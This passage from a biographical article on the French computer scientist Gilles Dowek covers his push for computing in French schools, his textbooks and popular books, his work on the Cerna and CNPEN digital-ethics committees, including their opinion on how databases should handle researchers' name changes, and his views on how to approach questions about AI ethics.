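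NSI has done worst with girls, since an optional course can't reach pupils who have already decided that it is not for them. In 2005 Dowek had called the lycée the last chance to teach computing widely to girls, who too often saw it as a boys' game. In 2025 only 2,332 girls took NSI in terminale, 15.5 per cent of the pupils on the course. The share in ISN before the reform was 23 per cent (Société informatique de France, 2026), and the number of girls has roughly halved since then.

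The lycée's structure is part of the problem, because pupils take three specialities in première and must drop one for terminale. The average speciality therefore loses a third of its pupils, but NSI loses 59.2 per cent. In the ministry inspectorate's report *La préparation aux formations et aux métiers du numérique et de l’informatique*, Alméras, Gaubert-Macon and colleagues (2024) attribute NSI's larger loss mainly to pupils' plans for higher education, and much less to loss of interest. They also found that only 58.1 per cent of eligible lycées offered NSI on site in 2023.

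SNT reaches everyone, so it is closer to what Dowek wanted. But the inspectors concluded that it was missing its aims and that schools too often treated it as a minor subject. The shortage he had pointed out in 2018 was one cause. Both courses started in 2019, but the ministry did not create the competitive exams for specialist computing teachers until 2020 and 2022, so teachers from all the other subjects filled the gap. Many still teach those hours, which makes it hard for the new specialists to find posts. The Société informatique de France (2026) noted in July 2026 that computing is still not a subject in its own right at collège.

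That month, a year after Dowek's death, the minister asked the council to rewrite SNT. The letter from the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale (2026) set a December 2026 deadline for a draft. From autumn 2027, the course will take two hours a week, one of them on artificial intelligence. The Société informatique de France (2026) welcomed the plan but calculated that it would need about 350,000 extra teaching hours a year, and asked again for trained teachers.

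### His textbooks and courses

Dowek had tried to help with the shortage of teachers. In 2011 he directed *Introduction à la science informatique*, a 376-page book for the people about to teach the new option, most of whom came from other subjects. Baudé says that nothing else like it existed at that level. Dowek also directed the team that wrote a 300-page textbook for the pupils, published in 2012. It introduces the four concepts and shows how they work together. The textbook is free online, and NSI classes have kept using it although the course it was written for no longer exists.

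Dowek himself taught university students. At École polytechnique he taught the principles of programming languages, and ten of his lectures there, each 90 minutes long, are on video. He contributed to the third-year logic course at ENS Paris-Saclay. He also taught the foundations of proof systems in a Paris research master's programme and published the course notes as *Proofs in Theories*.

During the Covid-19 pandemic he adopted the flipped classroom, in which students watch recorded lectures beforehand and spend the class on discussion. He kept the method when in-person teaching resumed, and his logic course still ran this way when he last updated his web page. He also thought beginners needed time. He told Université Paris-Saclay that learning computing was like learning to read, and that nobody can start on the basics in the morning and read difficult texts that afternoon.

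## How did he come to write for the public and to work on digital ethics?

Dowek published his first book, an introduction to logic called *La Logique*, in 1993. *Les métamorphoses du calcul* (2007), which came out in English in 2015 as *Computation, Proof, Machine*, was more ambitious. In it he described how mathematicians had long valued proof over calculation, and how calculation regained its importance in the 20th century. He also wondered why calculation had such a bad reputation that calling a person "calculating" is an insult.

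He summed up the thesis in an interview with Lescanne that December. Logicians, some computer scientists and working mathematicians had each found the axiomatic method, in which a proof contains only axioms and rules of deduction, insufficient. Dowek thought all three groups were missing the same ingredient, computation rules, and that solving a problem means combining steps of reasoning with steps of calculation. Deduction modulo theory formalizes this idea.

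Euclid's algorithm, one of the episodes he went back to, is a small example of how reasoning and calculation combine. Suppose we want to know whether 35 and 12 have a common factor other than 1. Any number that divides both also divides the remainder when we divide 35 by 12, which is 11. It must then divide the remainder when we divide 12 by 11, which is 1. So 35 and 12 have no common factor except 1. We need reasoning to see that a common factor always divides the remainder, but a single argument covers every pair of numbers, and after that we only have to divide.

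Dowek traced computation back from the 20th-century theory of computability through integral calculus and decimal notation to Euclid, and finally to Mesopotamia. Mathematics there was purely algorithmic and already very sophisticated, so the origin of the axiomatic method needed a new explanation. He did not claim to cover the whole history of mathematics, and pointed out that he had subtitled the book *une étonnante histoire de mathématiques*, "an astonishing story of mathematics", avoiding *des mathématiques*, which would have implied a complete history.

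He did not find it odd for a computer scientist to write such a book, because philosophers and scientists had often built the philosophy of science together, each contributing different material. But he distrusted general statements about computer science. Cryptology, computer architecture and automated proof seemed to him as different from one another as atomic physics, cell biology and chemistry.

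The interview ended with a question about the future of calculation. By 2007 mathematicians had used enormous computations to prove several theorems, including the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, and Thomas Hales's theorem on the densest way to pack spheres. Dowek noticed that these theorems came from more or less the same branch of geometry and wondered whether such proofs would appear in other branches. He also asked whether the computation was necessary. The four-colour theorem has a fairly short computational proof, but nobody knew a short axiomatic one. Perhaps nobody had looked hard enough, or perhaps none exists, which he thought mathematicians were still far from being able to prove.

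### Books on algorithms and language

From May 2014 to June 2021, Dowek wrote a monthly column in the popular science magazine *Pour la Science*. He also wrote for the public with Serge Abiteboul, who campaigned with him for computing in schools. In *Les mutations du cognitif*, an interview for the computing blog Binaire, Abiteboul and Dowek (2018) asked the philosopher Michel Serres how computing transforms the individual. Serres saw the change as part of a much older movement.

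Abiteboul and Dowek's book *Le temps des algorithmes* came out in 2017, and its English translation, *The Age of Algorithms*, in 2020. It starts with what an algorithm is and what it can't do, then turns to work, property, government, privacy and ecology, and ends by asking whether an algorithm can be intelligent or have feelings. In *Living in the Algorithmic Age*, a post for their English publisher, Abiteboul and Dowek (2020) reduced the argument to two claims. The first is that people fear algorithms because they don't understand them and so imagine "mysterious beings" with supernatural powers. The second is that algorithms have no intentions, since human beings designed them, and "they are what we want them to be."

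Dowek had already argued for teaching computing to children, and the first claim extends that argument to adults. He and Abiteboul wanted readers to be able to tell justified fears from unfounded ones, and did not blame every fear on ignorance.

The second claim is harder to accept as it stands, because it is not clear who "we" are. A defendant whose sentence depends on an algorithm did not design it. Even the designers may have little control, and Abiteboul and Dowek themselves compared the largest algorithms to cathedrals, with thousands of contributors. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because deep learning adjusts millions of parameters automatically and people often cannot interpret the result, as the computer scientist Max Dauchet explains in a chapter of Germain, Kirchner and Tessier's *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022). If algorithms have no intentions, people are responsible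 for what algorithms do, but it doesn't follow that people can control them.

On particular questions the two were more cautious. Haack (2021), in *The Age of Algorithms*, a review for American mathematicians, reports that they asked whether algorithms should replace judges in sentencing and answered "not yet". They were bolder about elections, arguing that a voter who chooses a candidate also accepts that candidate's views on matters where they disagree. They thought this was reasonable when communication was slow, but that now it is instant, a government could take account of those disagreements too. Haack does not explain how, writing only "somehow" in brackets. He liked the book and recommended it for introductory courses, noting that it has no bibliography but that readers can easily find more online.

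Dowek's next essay, *Ce dont on ne peut parler, il faut l'écrire* (2019), was about language. Its title means "What we cannot speak about, we must write" and reverses the last sentence of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which says that we must be silent about what we cannot speak about. Languages that people build deliberately, such as programming languages and the notation of logic, mostly exist in writing. In a passage in ENS Paris-Saclay's *Gilles Dowek, awarded the 2023 and 2024 medals by the French Academy*, Dowek suggested that people may be only at the start of a period in which carefully constructed languages free them from the limits of existing ones. He thought this could increase their powers of expression tenfold.

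In 2023 he turned to the theatre with *Qui a hacké Garoutzia ?* ("Who hacked Garoutzia?"), a play he wrote with Abiteboul and Laurence Devillers, a researcher in artificial intelligence.

### Cerna and CNPEN

By the time he started his column, Dowek had also helped to set up an ethics committee. Computer scientists had been slower than doctors to create such committees, though they too had reasons to want them. Dauchet (2014), in *Les informaticiens et l'éthique du numérique*, recalled that in the 1930s the Netherlands recorded its people's religious affiliations on punched cards to fund the different faiths fairly. The cards later helped the Nazi occupiers considerably. Dauchet conceded that informers with pencil and paper might have had the same effect, but he did not think computer scientists could disclaim responsibility for such matters.

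In 2010 two French research bodies, the CNRS and Inria, each began a study of how to handle the ethics of digital technology. Joseph Mariani coordinated one, and Claude Kirchner, who had developed deduction modulo with Dowek, coordinated the other. Both concluded that the field should follow the example of the life sciences, which had had a national ethics committee in France, the CCNE, since 1983. The two bodies agreed to share a committee, Cerna, which Allistene, the alliance of French research organisations in computing, set up in late 2012. Dowek served as a member, and Université Paris-Saclay credits him with a part in Cerna's creation but does not say what he did.

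Cerna had 19 members when Dauchet, its president, described it in 2014. About half were technologists, and the others came from fields such as law, philosophy and sociology. They served three-year terms, renewable once. The committee advised on research and its applications. It considered the use of digital products too large a subject, so it did not take up questions such as whether Facebook was a good thing. It started with robotics, the changing notion of anonymity and the use of personal data in research. Dauchet later recalled that the members had struggled at first to produce opinions, because the topics were hard to define and fewer people were interested in them.

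Dowek was also a member of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital policy. He lists his membership on his web page without dates.

CNPEN, the national pilot committee for digital ethics, had a broader mandate than Cerna. In July 2019 Édouard Philippe, then prime minister, asked the president of the CCNE to create it, and its members first met that December. It was meant to prepare for a permanent committee like the CCNE. Its members took up questions from the government or chose their own, but could only make recommendations. Many of them, including Dowek, had served on Cerna.

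CNPEN issued its opinions collectively. Dowek belonged to the eight-member working group that prepared its sixth opinion, on researchers who change their names, but the rapporteurs were Éric Germain and Catherine Tessier. The members present adopted the text unanimously in June 2023, so its arguments are the committee's, although Dowek had made his own proposals on the subject.

### Can a program have values?

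Dowek's own chapter in the 2022 CNPEN book was "Un objet informatique a-t-il une éthique ?" ("Does a computing object have an ethics?"). According to Germain and colleagues, who edited the book, he stressed a complication specific to digital ethics, which has to study tensions between people's moral values and those found in a programmed object. In medicine, a doctor and a patient may disagree about what matters most, but there is no need to consider the values of a scalpel.

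He had been putting similar questions to computer scientists for some time. In *Machine learning et éthique*, the abstract of a talk, Dowek (2020) wrote that computing raises very different ethical questions from those medicine has raised since Hippocrates. He thought people would have to rethink privacy, transparency and intelligibility, and ask whether an algorithm or a robot can have values. He found it most unexpected that this reopened the question of what makes human beings singular, which people had thought settled.

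In April 2022 he returned to the subject in another talk, *Ethical challenges for artificial intelligence* (Dowek, 2022). He added that the people involved in a program's decisions must be able to understand them if anyone is to be accountable. In both abstracts he left open whether a program can have values.

A program can put one value before another without intending anything, so a programmed object can contain values even if, as he and Abiteboul claim, algorithms have no intentions. HAL, the French open archive for research papers, gives each author an identifier, by default their first name and surname. When CNPEN examined it in 2023, nobody could change this identifier after registration. The rule puts the stability of the archive ahead of the author's choice, whether or not its designers thought about people who change their names.

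### When a researcher changes name

Dowek took a particular interest in proper names in the digital age. He told Université Paris-Saclay that our personal data today are often our email addresses or telephone numbers, and he proposed other ways for databases to handle name changes, to respect people's choices. CNPEN's *Rétroactivité d’un changement de nom dans les documents scientifiques numériques* (2023), his working group's opinion, covers the subject in detail.

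The question came from Inria, whose president told the committee in April 2022 that researchers were asking the institute to delete or alter old documents that showed a former identity. French law gave them little help, because a change of name applies only to the future. The law distinguishes between correcting information that was wrong when recorded and updating information that was right at the time. In April 2023 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that a former employer need not alter old documents for someone who had changed name and sex.

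People change their names for many reasons, including religion, gender, nationality, marriage and divorce, and CNPEN declined to rank them. It saw a conflict between people's control over how scientific documents identify them and the integrity of those documents, which researchers need to be able to trust. It was also concerned about privacy, because in some countries a visible link between a person's old and new names can put them in danger.

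The committee invented several researchers to show what goes wrong. Camille Davant becomes Camille Daprès in 1991 (the surnames suggest "before" and "after"). Alice, who doesn't know this, looks up Davant and finds that the publications stop in 1991. If she cites the early work, Daprès gets no credit for it, which can matter in decisions about jobs and promotions. The error arises because the database uses names as permanent identifiers, so it lists one person as two.

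In 2021, several scientific publishers began offering to replace an author's old name everywhere, but it is hard to find every copy and every citation. For example, Bob follows links to papers by Jetz Dupont and opens files signed by Jadis Dupont. He works out that they are the same person but doesn't know which name to cite. In another example, Charlie searches for Dominique Davant, whose papers a thesis supervisor has recommended, and finds nothing. A keyword search then turns up one of the papers, signed by Alix Daprès and a co-author, and Charlie realises that Davant and Daprès are the same person. An incomplete replacement can therefore reveal what it was meant to hide. Grammar can reveal it too, since French adjectives and participles may show an author's gender, as do many Slavic surnames.

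Another option is to add a new version under the new name and keep the original in the archive. This preserves the historical record, but co-authors must agree, and anyone who compares the versions can still see the change.

CNPEN preferred to take names out of the stored documents. Each researcher would have a neutral identifier, a meaningless string like those the international ORCID system already gives to authors. If Camille's were 4127, every paper by Camille or citing Camille would contain 4127 in place of the name. When someone opened a paper, the software would look up the current name in a separate table and display it. A reader would have seen "Camille Davant" in 1990 and would see "Camille Daprès" in the same paper today. Changing the name would take one new entry in the table and leave the stored paper as it was. Alice's citation would point to 4127, so Camille would get the credit.

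The table would also keep the earlier names. Camille would control it, but a recognised authority would maintain it and give access to people with a legitimate reason, such as investigators of research misconduct or historians who need to know what name somebody wrote under.

This is a good design for future papers, but the committee admitted that it would be difficult or even impossible to apply to every copy of existing ones in circulation. The software would also have to adjust the grammar around each name. The table would create a danger too, because it would hold in one place all the links that some people most need to keep secret. CNPEN did not say who should run it, and recommended studying the governance and technical details before anyone adopted the system. The committee wanted archives to keep the original version in every case.

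### What to ask first about AI

In 2023 Dowek gave a talk on artificial intelligence, "Comment l'IA peut changer le monde" ("How AI can change the world"), at a philosophy meeting named after Michel Serres. SIF later printed an extract. He told the audience that he was trying to understand the world we live in, not especially to reassure them. He did not think people could understand it if they began by asking whether a thing was good or bad. He said people should first ask what it is, how it works and where it comes from, and only then ask the moral question.

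If a system is already harming people, they may not be able to wait for the first three answers. The name changes are a fair test, because some people acted quickly and others studied the problem first. Publishers started replacing names in 2021, without consulting researchers as far as CNPEN knew, and some authors no longer had to see their old names on their papers. The committee took fourteen months to answer Inria, and its preferred solution does little for papers already in circulation. But its examples of Bob and Charlie show how a quick fix can expose the people it is meant to protect, a risk the committee found by asking how databases and citations work. The publishers had reason to act before anyone fully understood the problem, but they needed to understand it better than they did.

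With AI, there may also be nobody who can say exactly how a system works. If we needed a full explanation of a deep-learning program before asking the moral question, we might never get to ask it. Dowek's own condition from 2022 suggests a way out. If people must understand a program's decisions before anyone can be accountable for them, then failing to understand a program is already a reason not to let it make certain decisions, such as how long someone should spend in prison. "How does it work?" is then partly a moral question, and one can't always settle it before the others. His order of questions is good advice for someone trying to understand AI, as he said he was, but a court or a regulator will sometimes have to decide before the first three are answered.
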